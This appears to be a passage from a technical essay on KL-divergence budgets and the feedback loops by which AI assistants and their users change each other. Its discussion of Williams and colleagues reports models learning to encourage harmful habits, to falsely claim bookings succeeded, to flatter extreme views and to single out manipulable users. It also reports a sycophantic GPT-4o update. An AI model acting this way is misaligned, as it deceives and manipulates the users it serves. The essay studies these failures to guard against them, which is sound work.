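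The flattery loop is a special case. Its data are the reward for flattery, which shifts by b for each unit of change in the share, so s = b. The gradient changes by one for each unit of change in the reward, so L = 1. The curvature comes entirely from the KL penalty and equals β/[q · (1 − q)], which is at least 4β. The theorem's condition therefore becomes b/(4β) < 1, the same as before.

A KL penalty adds curvature to the objective, which retraining can need in a feedback loop but not when the reward is fixed. Without the penalty, the average reward is linear in q. Perdomo and colleagues show that without curvature, retraining can fail to settle however weak the feedback is. In their example, the best model for the current data is always at the opposite extreme from the current model, so retraining alternates between the two extremes forever. They suggest adding a quadratic penalty to supply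 the missing curvature. According to a review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), later methods also use regularisation to slow retraining and prevent large jumps between versions.

The theorem makes the strong assumption that a model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. It does not cover users whose reactions depend on the assistants they used before. For example, someone who has used a flattering assistant for a year may react to a plain one differently from someone who has never used an assistant.

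Another mismatch is that the original theorem measures change in a model's parameters, while users see only its output. Two networks with very different parameters can give the same replies. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the data depend on the model's predictions instead, which is closer to how KL divergence compares policies.

### Why a stable policy can be a bad one

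The goal of retraining is a model that fits the data it causes. This may not be the model with the lowest loss once its effect on the data is counted, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal. They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast.

Suppose that a certain kind of coin comes up heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that each percentage point added to the forecast raises the actual chance by 0.3 points. (For coins of the opposite kind, everything is reversed.) Retraining settles on a forecast of 64.3%, which is exactly right. A forecast of 75% is wrong, since the actual chance is then only 67.5%, but it has a lower average squared error, 0.225 compared with 0.230, because it makes the coin more predictable, which more than offsets the inaccuracy.

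The optimum looks less attractive when the coin is replaced with a person. A system that minimises its loss with its own influence included can do so by making people easier to predict or to please, so an optimal policy may have created whichever tastes lower its loss the most. Stability does not guarantee a good result for users either, because a stable policy may have settled on tastes that it created itself.

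Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss is sufficiently curved, the distance between the two is at most 2 · s · M/γ, where M limits how much the loss can change when the data change. When feedback is strong, this bound allows a large gap. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case where the sensitivity is between half the convergence limit and the limit itself, and retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

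This can happen with a variant of the coin that is fair when the forecast is 50% and whose chance of heads rises by 0.8 points for each point added to the forecast. A forecast of 60% leads to a 58% chance of heads, so retraining lowers the forecast to 58%, then to 56.4%, and eventually to 50%. At 50%, the squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast for this coin. With a forecast of 100%, the coin would land heads 90% of the time and the average squared error would be 0.10.

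### When the policy also changes the situation

An assistant's replies affect not only users' ratings but also what users ask next, what they do and which problems they bring back. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to this case, where both the reward and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another depend on the deployed policy.

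They use an example with one situation and two actions to show that a stable policy can again fall short of the best one. If the policy takes action a a share θ of the time, the reward is 0.5 − cθ for a and 0.5 + cθ for b, for some small positive c, so taking a more often lowers its reward and raises b's. Always choosing b is stable and earns 0.5. Choosing a 25% of the time earns an average of 0.5 + c/8, because it makes b more valuable. An assistant would be in this position if its criticism made its praise worth more to users. If its developer only retrained it on the latest ratings, it would drift towards constant praise, because praise would earn more in every round.

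For convergence, Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty on how often the policy visits each situation and takes each action there. With S situations, retraining converges if the penalty coefficient λ satisfies

λ > 12 · S^1.5 · (2e_r + 5S · e_p)/(1 − g)^4,

where e_r and e_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and of the transitions, and g is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step it lies in the future. More situations, stronger reactions and longer horizons all call for a larger penalty. Sensitive transitions matter more than sensitive rewards, because their term contains an extra factor of S.

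The bound is far too conservative to use directly. With ten situations, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and transitions that don't react at all, it requires a λ of about 76,000. If no single reward exceeds 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so a penalty that large would leave reward with almost no influence on the policy.

Much smaller penalties worked in the experiments. An agent moved a figure across a grid towards a goal, while other agents, each with a slightly different map, could override its moves by giving up some reward. After every retraining, the other agents adjusted to the new policy. With λ = 1, retraining failed to settle if they responded very sharply to small differences in value. When they responded moderately sharply, retraining settled only if λ was large enough, and it settled faster as λ grew. The flattery loop shows the same pattern.

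The result from Mandal and colleagues does not yet cover KL budgets, because its quadratic penalty favours spreading visits evenly and has no reference policy. They write that their results extend easily to any penalty with enough curvature, which could include KL divergence between visit frequencies, but they note that one step of the proof relies on the quadratic form. The usual penalty for language models compares only actions, and they warn that methods working directly on the policy may not converge in a changing environment.

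After a release, the developer sees the new environment only through the released policy's conversations. If the policy never criticises anyone, the developer cannot learn from the data how its present users would take criticism. The limited-data version of the theorem therefore assumes that the released policy already sometimes does whatever the best policy for the new environment would do. A tight KL limit on each update makes this assumption more plausible.

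Later work has relaxed some of these restrictions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) proves that regularised retraining also converges in environments that a limited set of features can describe, so a developer need not list every situation. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies how to find the optimal policy instead of a stable one. It shows that the objective has gradient dominance, which roughly means that a policy far from the best one still has a clear direction of improvement. But for an assistant, reaching that optimum could mean steering users more effectively.

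### Old ratings and new requests

Between rounds, the policy trains against a reward model that learned from earlier ratings. Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how wrong this model's average score can be once the policy and the prompts have changed. The limit is the reward model's root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by a factor that is at most the product of two numbers, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in the policy. Each number is the square root of an average squared probability ratio.

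The policy's number for a move from 5% to 17.3% flattery is 1.15. If requests for feedback meanwhile grow from 20% to 60% of all prompts, the number for the prompts is

√(0.2 · 3² + 0.8 · 0.5²) = 1.41.

Together they give 1.62, so a typical error of 0.10 on the training data could become an error of up to 0.16 in the average score. More of the increase comes from the users than from the policy, and a KL budget limits only the policy's part. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is fixed. If users have changed their minds about what a good reply is, the error from relying on old ratings can exceed 0.16.

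### Simulated users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns from user ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on conversations with users simulated by other language models. In each round, the simulated users rated the conversations, and the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths served as thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples for KTO, a direct alignment method. The updated model then held the next round of conversations.

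The model began with almost no harmful behaviour in most of the four settings. In one setting, users of a therapy app described problems such as gambling or drug use, and some wanted the app to approve. The model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool always failed, and users disliked hearing about errors but could not see the tool's output. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. On political questions, it learned to agree even with extreme views. These changes appeared within a few rounds, as did similar ones in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

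The remaining setting comes closest to a policy that changes its users. Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users went ahead, so it earned reward by changing what people did. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic for users in general, but argue that a model could identify the users it does fit.

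They tested such targeting in the therapy setting by making only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from notes about their character and behaved properly with almost everyone else. It learned to treat the two groups differently even faster when the notes differed only in whether the user's favourite colour was red or blue. When the opening messages were identical, so that only the later conversation could reveal a user's type, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

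The flattery loop suggests why a penalty may not prevent this. Suppose β is 1, feedback strength is 4 for 98% of users and 10 for the rest, and the policy can distinguish the two groups. The majority then see flattery in 6.4% of replies and the minority in over 99%. Across all users, the share is only 8.2% and the average divergence is 0.06 nats, so here too the average hides how much flattery the minority see. The stability condition protects everyone only if b is the feedback strength of the most responsive group.

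It is unknown whether a KL term helped in these experiments. Most runs used KTO with a β of 0.1, so the harmful behaviour developed despite some restraint. Williams and colleagues did not change β in the two main mitigations they tried. In describing the algorithm, they do not specify whether the reference stayed at the original model or moved with each round. If it moved, the restraint on total drift would have been weak.

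The mitigations tested had mixed results. Adding safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the resulting model no longer lied about successful bookings but steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often did not change after training, and a model trained with safety data could even score better than before while still encouraging harm.

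All the users were simulated, and how they rated responses did not change between rounds. Williams and colleagues distinguish gaming feedback, which exploits existing flaws in people's judgment, from tampering with it, which changes people more lastingly, and they classify their results as gaming. The study is good evidence that a policy can adapt to its users' weaknesses, but it does not test whether users' standards then shift and affect the next round.

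### An update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. OpenAI reported that May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

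The account gives no KL divergence, so we cannot tell whether a budget would have stopped the update. It does show that users' approval in a short trial is weak evidence of a model's quality when the model's fault is a tendency to seek approval. The feedback loop was incomplete because the rollback came before any later model could learn from users who had grown used to the flattery.

### Evidence that users change

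In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) point out that a recommender trained for long-term engagement has an incentive to shift people's preferences towards whatever is easiest to satisfy. They train a model of users on their interactions with earlier recommenders, then use it to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change what people want. In their simulations, recommenders trained for long-term engagement made manipulative recommendations, and penalising unwanted preference shifts reduced these while keeping users engaged. The predictions become less certain as the new recommender's behaviour differs more from that of those earlier systems.

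Psychology research suggests where feedback might be strongest. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews studies in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Even asking people for a rating can shape the preference it is meant to record. If this carries over to assistants, b would be larger for matters on which users have no settled view, such as the right tone for feedback on a draft, than for factual questions, such as when a train leaves. Kanwal and Tran argue that developers should govern influence on preferences, since some of it is welcome. For example, people often want a teacher to change their taste.

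Recent methods for learning from deployed systems mostly leave out the system's influence on its users. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) trains writing assistants on the corrections that users make to drafts. An assistant scores higher when people edit its drafts less, with a KL penalty for moving away from the model that wrote the original drafts. The theory assumes that the probability of a given edit to a given draft stays the same. If people instead tire of correcting the assistant, or adopt its style, they edit less and the score improves even though the drafts have not. The experiments use simulated users, some of whom edit differently from those in the training data, but the assistant doesn't cause the difference.

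One part of their method would still limit a feedback loop. They use the edits in different ways to train several policies in advance, and a simple algorithm chooses among them during deployment based on how much people edit. The system therefore cannot diverge further from the reference than the most distant of these policies, whatever users come to reward. This limit lasts until the developer trains a new set of policies on the latest edits.

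None of these studies measures b, the number on which the flattery loop's stability depends. A developer could estimate it by showing two random groups of users different amounts of flattery, and later asking both groups to rate the same saved replies. Suppose one group has seen flattery in 5% of replies and the other in 15%, and after a month they rate flattering replies 0.2 and 0.6 points above plain ones. The estimate of b is then (0.6 − 0.2)/(0.15 − 0.05) = 4, so β should be above 1. If habits take longer than a month to form, the true value of b would be higher.

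## Separate budgets for the AI and for the human

A KL budget can hold an assistant close to its reference policy while its users change a great deal. One proposed remedy is a second budget that limits how far the human's behaviour may move from its own baseline. Li and Song trained a system with both budgets, but the "human" in their experiments was a neural network. A budget for real people is hard to define and even harder to enforce.

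### Why one budget is not enough

The full record of an interaction contains every action by the AI, every action by the person, and everything their environment returns, such as a program's output. The probability of the record is the product of the probabilities of these events, each conditional on the record so far. The AI's policy gives the probabilities of the AI's actions, the person's policy gives those of the person's actions, and the environment's rules give those of what it returns.

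As with the tokens of a reply, the log ratio between the new and the baseline policies splits into a sum over steps. The factors for the surroundings cancel, provided that their rules have not changed, and averaging over new interactions gives

KL(new interactions‖baseline interactions) = E[Σ KL of the AI at each step] + E[Σ KL of the person at each step].

The divergence at each step compares the new policy with the baseline policy, given the same record so far. Both terms are averaged over the new interactions. If the person's policy stays the same, the person's term is zero and a budget on the AI limits the divergence of the whole interaction, but the AI's budget does not limit the person's term when the person changes.

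In an invented example, a study assistant either answers a question outright or gives a hint, and the student then hands in the result with or without checking it. At first the assistant answers outright 20% of the time, and the student skips the check after 10% of outright answers and 5% of hints. Some months later, the assistant answers outright 30% of the time, and the student skips the check after 60% of outright answers but still 5% of hints.

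| Outcome | Baseline | New | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright answer, unchecked | 2% | 18% | 0.396 nats |
| Outright answer, checked | 18% | 12% | −0.049 nats |
| Hint, unchecked | 4% | 3.5% | −0.005 nats |
| Hint, checked | 76% | 66.5% | −0.089 nats |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.253 nats |

The assistant's term is 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.2) + 0.7 · ln(0.7/0.8) = 0.028 nats. The student's divergence is 0.751 nats after an outright answer and zero after a hint, so its average is 0.3 · 0.751 = 0.225 nats. The two terms add up to the total in the table.

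The assistant would be within a budget of 0.03 nats here. If the student had not changed, that budget would have guaranteed that unchecked work, which began at 6%, never exceeded 12.6%. Unchecked work is now at 21.5%, although the assistant's change alone would have raised it only to 6.5%, and the student's alone to 16%. Adding a budget of 0.05 nats for the student would limit the whole interaction to 0.08 nats and unchecked work to 17.5%.

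The assistant also affects how much of the student's budget a given change uses. If it had kept answering outright 20% of the time, the same change in the student would have measured 0.150 nats instead of 0.225, because the situation where the student behaves differently would have come up less often.

The human budget can miss manipulation because it counts changes in how a person reacts, but not new outcomes that existing reactions produce. If an assistant learns a persuasive phrase that would always have worked on someone, that person's policy has not changed. In Williams and colleagues' terms, a human budget can detect tampering, which changes people, but not gaming, which exploits them as they are.

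The measurement also depends on where the record starts. If the record covers every conversation since the student first used the assistant, and the student learns from experience in a fixed way, the baseline student would have reacted identically after the same conversations. The divergence is then zero however much the student has learned. Learned habits count as change only if the record restarts, for example with each new session.

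### Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment

Li and Song's method, Bidirectional Cognitive Alignment (BiCA), trains an AI agent and a human surrogate together. In the notation used here, training minimises

task loss + λ_A · max(0, KL_A − ε_A) + λ_H · max(0, KL_H − ε_H) + other costs.

KL_A is the AI's divergence from its initial policy, and KL_H is the surrogate's divergence from its own. Dual ascent adjusts the two multipliers. The other costs discourage messages that carry a lot of information, differences between the two agents' internal representations, and interventions by an instructor.

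The main test was a navigation task on an 8×8 grid, with obstacles on 20–30% of the squares during training. The AI moves but sees only the 3×3 area around it. The surrogate sees the whole map and sends short messages from a fixed vocabulary of compass directions, the numbers 1 to 4, two landmarks and two compound commands. The AI can reply with requests and proposals. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, while each step deducts 1, each collision 5 and each word 0.05. Episodes last at most 80 steps.

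The surrogate is a recurrent network with a table that determines which message it sends in which context. When the AI sends a message or the instructor intervenes, the surrogate has a 10% chance of revising this table. 5% of its words change at random to imitate human error. The system has three other networks. One develops the AI's side of the message code, another translates the surrogate's internal representation into the AI's, and the third, the instructor, decides when to give guidance.

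With BiCA, the pair reached the goal in 85.5% of episodes, compared with 70.3% for a baseline in which only the AI adapted. It also needed fewer steps, 53.8 on average against 59.7. Li and Song report even larger differences on their measures of co-adaptation, such as 84.3% against 19.5% for "protocol convergence". But the baseline had no network for learning a protocol, so a large gap on that measure was almost inevitable. A second task, in which surrogates explored a two-dimensional map of images, had no baseline.

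### What the experiment shows about budgets

The full system succeeded more often than the simpler baseline, but this does not show that the budgets helped. The baseline fixes the surrogate's behaviour and also leaves out the protocol network, the translation network and the instructor, any of which could account for the 15-percentage-point difference. A surrogate that never changes has a divergence of zero, so the baseline would satisfy any human budget.

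A run with everything except the budgets would have been the natural test, but none of the 15 variants that Li and Song trained removes them. The closest comparison is between a variant with tight budgets and one with loose budgets:

| | Tight budgets | Loose budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 6.25% | 15.6% |
| Success rate, in-distribution | 10% | 0% |
| Success rate, out-of-distribution | 0% | 20% |
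| Average steps, out of 80 | 76.1 | 75.4 |
| Average reward | −82.3 | −65.9 |

Li and Song conclude that looser budgets improve success and efficiency, but the evidence is very weak. All 15 variants succeeded in only 3% to 16% of episodes, while the full system reached 85.5% in the main experiment, which was supposed to use the same environment. They do not explain the difference. Budget effects measured in variants that nearly always fail may not hold for a system that usually succeeds.

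The number of episodes also seems small. Li and Song describe 100 episodes for each of five random seeds, but every overall success rate in the table of variants is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests 32 episodes per variant. In that case, tight budgets succeeded in two episodes and loose budgets in five. If the budgets made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 43% of the time. The order is reversed in the in-distribution column, which covers conditions like those in training.

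It is also unclear what "tight" and "loose" mean. In one description, the variants differ in the multipliers λ_A and λ_H, which the algorithm is supposed to adjust by itself. In another, they differ in a "budget scale" of 0.1, 0.5 or 1.0. Li and Song don't report the budgets or the final divergences in nats, so neither description shows how far the agents could drift. The only divergence they quantify is a perturbation of about 0.02, which they applied to the message code to see how strongly the pair's success responded.

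The human budget would not work on real users because they have no parameters for its penalty to act on. In the training algorithm, λ_H enters only the surrogate's update, and the AI's update uses only λ_A. The penalty therefore restrains only the surrogate, and nothing discourages the AI from pushing the surrogate towards the limit.

Li and Song acknowledge that they used surrogates, simple grids and a small fixed vocabulary, and that 80-step episodes cannot show how co-evolution proceeds over the long term. Comparing internal representations, they note, may also require too much computation for large models. They add that KL budgets set a technical limit but do not settle how much influence over people's thinking is appropriate. The experiment is best read as showing that one can write down and run a training objective with two budgets.

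### A budget for real people

A developer can train only the AI, not the people who use it, so a budget for human divergence has to limit the AI's effect on people. To do this, the developer needs a baseline, a comparison group, a measure of behaviour and a way to adjust the AI's training based on the result.

The simplest baseline is how people behaved before they used the system, but it attributes to the AI changes that have other causes. Students get older, colleagues pass on habits, and people learn what to expect from rival products. In devices that people control with their bodies, the signals also shift. *A Framework for Optimizing Co-adaptation in Body-Machine Interfaces* names physiological processes in the user as one reason such devices are hard to keep stable in long use.

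A randomised comparison group separates the AI's effect from other causes of change in users' behaviour. Suppose students skip the check 10% of the time at the start of the year. By the end, students who used the new assistant skip it 30% of the time, while a randomly chosen group who used the reference assistant skip it 20% of the time. The new assistant's users are 0.154 nats from their own starting behaviour but only 0.028 nats from the comparison group. The smaller figure measures the new assistant's effect relative to the reference assistant. It excludes any effect the two assistants share, so a developer who also wants to know the effect of having any assistant needs a third group that has none.

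The measure has to compare behaviour in the same situations. The simplest way is to give both groups the same tasks and count their responses. Small groups make this unreliable because chance differences inflate the estimated divergence. For two groups of n people who behave identically, with one observation per person and k possible responses, the estimate averages about (k − 1)/n nats. Two groups of 50 would average about 0.02 nats on a yes-or-no measure without any real difference, nearly as much as the effect in the example. With ten possible responses, it is about 0.18. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 30% from one of 20% takes roughly 290 people in each group.

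An average can also hide large changes in a few users, just as it can hide large divergences in the AI. The problem is worse for people because each person is in only one group, so the developer cannot observe how that person would have behaved with the other assistant. The developer can still compare subgroups, such as new users or people under 18.

To make training account for the human budget, the developer could add a model that predicts how a candidate policy would change people, and penalise the policy when the predicted divergence exceeds the budget. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues did something similar for recommender systems. Such predictions become less certain for unfamiliar policies, so a budget on the AI would help keep the human budget meaningful. But predicted change is another proxy, and training could produce replies that change people in ways the model fails to predict. The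 developer would still need to test each version on people before its general release. A trial takes months if habits form slowly, so its results can block a release but cannot guide individual training steps.

Even a perfect measurement of how much a person's behavior has changed would not show whether the change was good or bad. A student who goes from catching 10% of the assistant's mistakes to catching 60% has moved 0.75 nats, and so has one who goes from accepting 10% of its answers unchecked to accepting 60%. A budget tight enough to prevent the second change would also prevent the first.

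The asymmetry of KL divergence makes matters worse. A human budget of 0.2 nats would allow someone who checks one answer in ten to stop checking, but not to start checking nine in ten, which would require 1.76 nats. To protect existing skills, a developer could limit the divergence in the opposite direction or test the skills directly.

### Limiting influence on preferences

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence that avoids some of these problems. In their framework, constructive alignment, a person's preferences are part of the state of the system and change as the person interacts with the AI. They compare the preferences θ that a person would have at time t under the AI's policy π with those the person would have under a baseline policy π0:

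gap(t) = d(E[θ at time t under π], E[θ at time t under π0]),

where d is some measure of distance. The gaps may add up to at most a budget B over the whole period, and none may exceed a cap δ.

Each gap is measured from what would otherwise have happened, so changes that would have occurred anyway use none of the budget. Because the gaps are added up, a lasting change uses more of the budget than a passing one. With monthly measurements, if an assistant shifts a preference by 0.1 on some scale, the shift uses 0.1 of the budget if it disappears after a month and 1.2 if it lasts a year.

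Kanwal and Tran intend the cap δ to limit how quickly preferences change, but as written it limits the size of the gap at any time, so a sudden jump from zero to δ would satisfy it. To limit speed, the constraint would have to apply to the change in the gap from one step to the next. The formula also averages preferences before comparing them, so opposite shifts can cancel. For example, if an assistant is equally likely to push a person towards either of two extremes, the average stays in the middle and the gap is zero.

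Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave the baseline open. In many settings it could be a policy that intervenes as little as possible, but for an educational system they suggest a human tutor, who is supposed to change what students care about. An assistant that taught as well as a good tutor might then use little of its budget, even if it changed its students considerably. The choice of baseline therefore helps separate teaching from manipulation. They also point out that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve harm, as in addiction.

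Their other constraints address the quality of a change more directly. Under these constraints, factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference must not increase on average, and the person should still endorse the course of events at the end of the period. Immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values should not come into lasting conflict, and the system should preserve a person's options when it is unsure what they want. An assistant that taught a student to check sources could pass these tests, while one that encouraged blind trust might fail the test for factual errors. Endorsement is a weaker safeguard because the system may have shaped the preferences the person uses to judge it.

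A stricter alternative would accept only policies that are at least as good as inaction according to every preference the person might come to hold. Kanwal and Tran describe this criterion, from earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, and object that inaction always passes, so following the rule would often mean doing nothing. Their framework avoids this by allowing some influence, but someone must then decide how much. They report no experiments and leave B, δ, the distance measure and the baseline open. When preferences can't be observed, they suggest comparing people's actions in a fixed situation, which again raises the practical problems of groups, tasks and sample sizes.

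### Experiments in which people and machines adapt

The best evidence on how real people and a machine adapt together comes from devices that people control with nerve or muscle signals. A program called a decoder turns the signals into movement and can learn while its user learns. Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, describes an experiment in which 14 people tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target. Each person did 16 five-minute trials.

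Both sides adapted. In all 14 people, the relation between muscle activity and the intended direction of movement changed within trials. These changes shrank over the session, and tracking was more accurate in the second half.

Madduri modelled the user and the decoder as players in a game, each minimising a loss. The decoder is a matrix that turns muscle signals into cursor velocity, and its loss is the squared tracking error plus a coefficient times the sum of the matrix's squared entries. In the model, the user's loss has the same form, with a matrix called the encoder that turns what the user sees into muscle signals. Both losses penalise large matrix entries without capping them, whereas a KL budget limits divergence from a reference policy. The nearest KL equivalent would measure divergence from a decoder that never moves the cursor.

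In the model, the penalties are necessary for a stable outcome. The cursor's movement depends on the product of the two matrices, so a strong signal with a weak decoder can track as well as a weak signal with a strong decoder. Without penalties, nothing determines which combination the pair settles on.

The experiment compared two levels of the decoder's penalty. Tracking improved about equally with both, but the size of the users' estimated encoders differed. Changing only the decoder's penalty therefore changed how people acted. A developer who measures only an assistant's performance could miss a similar shift in its users.

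The decoder's learning rate mattered more for performance. With a fast decoder, users tracked worse and their encoders changed less within a trial. Madduri suggests that the decoder changed too quickly for users to follow. The learning rate controls the size of each update, so this result is more relevant to per-update limits than to budgets. It also shows that little change in people is not always a good sign, since a human budget would have been easier to meet with the fast decoder, even though performance was worse.

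In these experiments, influence over the user is partly the purpose. *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework* (Gillam, 2026) reports on the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and interviews its senior authors, Amy Orsborn and Samuel Burden. Burden's example is rehabilitation, where an interface could draw out movements that people find hard to make when instructed. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025) tested three learning algorithms that let a machine select which of several possible outcomes it and a human player would reach. A tight human budget would defeat the purpose of a rehabilitation interface, but the same ability to steer people would be the main danger in an assistant that seeks its users' approval.

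In *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015) prove that, under the assumptions of their model, a decoder that adapts along with its user cannot outperform the best fixed decoder combined with optimal learning by the user. If a developer could find that fixed decoder in advance, setting the AI's budget to zero from then on would not reduce performance. But it is hard to find, because which decoder is best depends on how people will learn to use it.

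In *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, a comment on the published study, Waggoner (2026) argues that the study's estimates describe the user and decoder as a pair and do not uniquely identify how the user changed. Each encoder estimate is a straight-line fit to what the user did over a short period. When the decoder changes, the user faces different situations, so the fit can change even if the user still reacts in the same way.

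Suppose that muscle activity rises in proportion to the cursor's distance from the target up to 1 cm and then stays level. The fitted slope is 1 with errors of half a centimetre but 0.25 with errors of 4 cm, so a user can appear to change while following the same rule throughout. Waggoner proves that a user whose reactions do vary can also produce the same estimates as one who never changes, for instance if stronger and weaker reactions cancel within a period. The proof does not show that this happened with Madduri's participants.

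As one solution, Waggoner proposes making small random adjustments to the decoder that do not depend on what the user does. The user's response to these adjustments helps distinguish a change in how the user reacts from a change in the situation the user is reacting to. Longer experiments that restart the decoder less often could also show which changes last.

An assistant's developer has the same problem when estimating change from ordinary conversations. If the new assistant attracts harder questions, its users may check more answers only because the questions are harder. Random probes would help here too. In a small random share of conversations, the developer could show the new assistant's replies to people used to the reference assistant, then compare their reactions with those of the new assistant's regular users to the same replies. The probes should use the new assistant's replies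 because the person's term in the divergence is an average over new interactions. Probes that used only the reference assistant's replies would miss habits that appear only in response to the new one.
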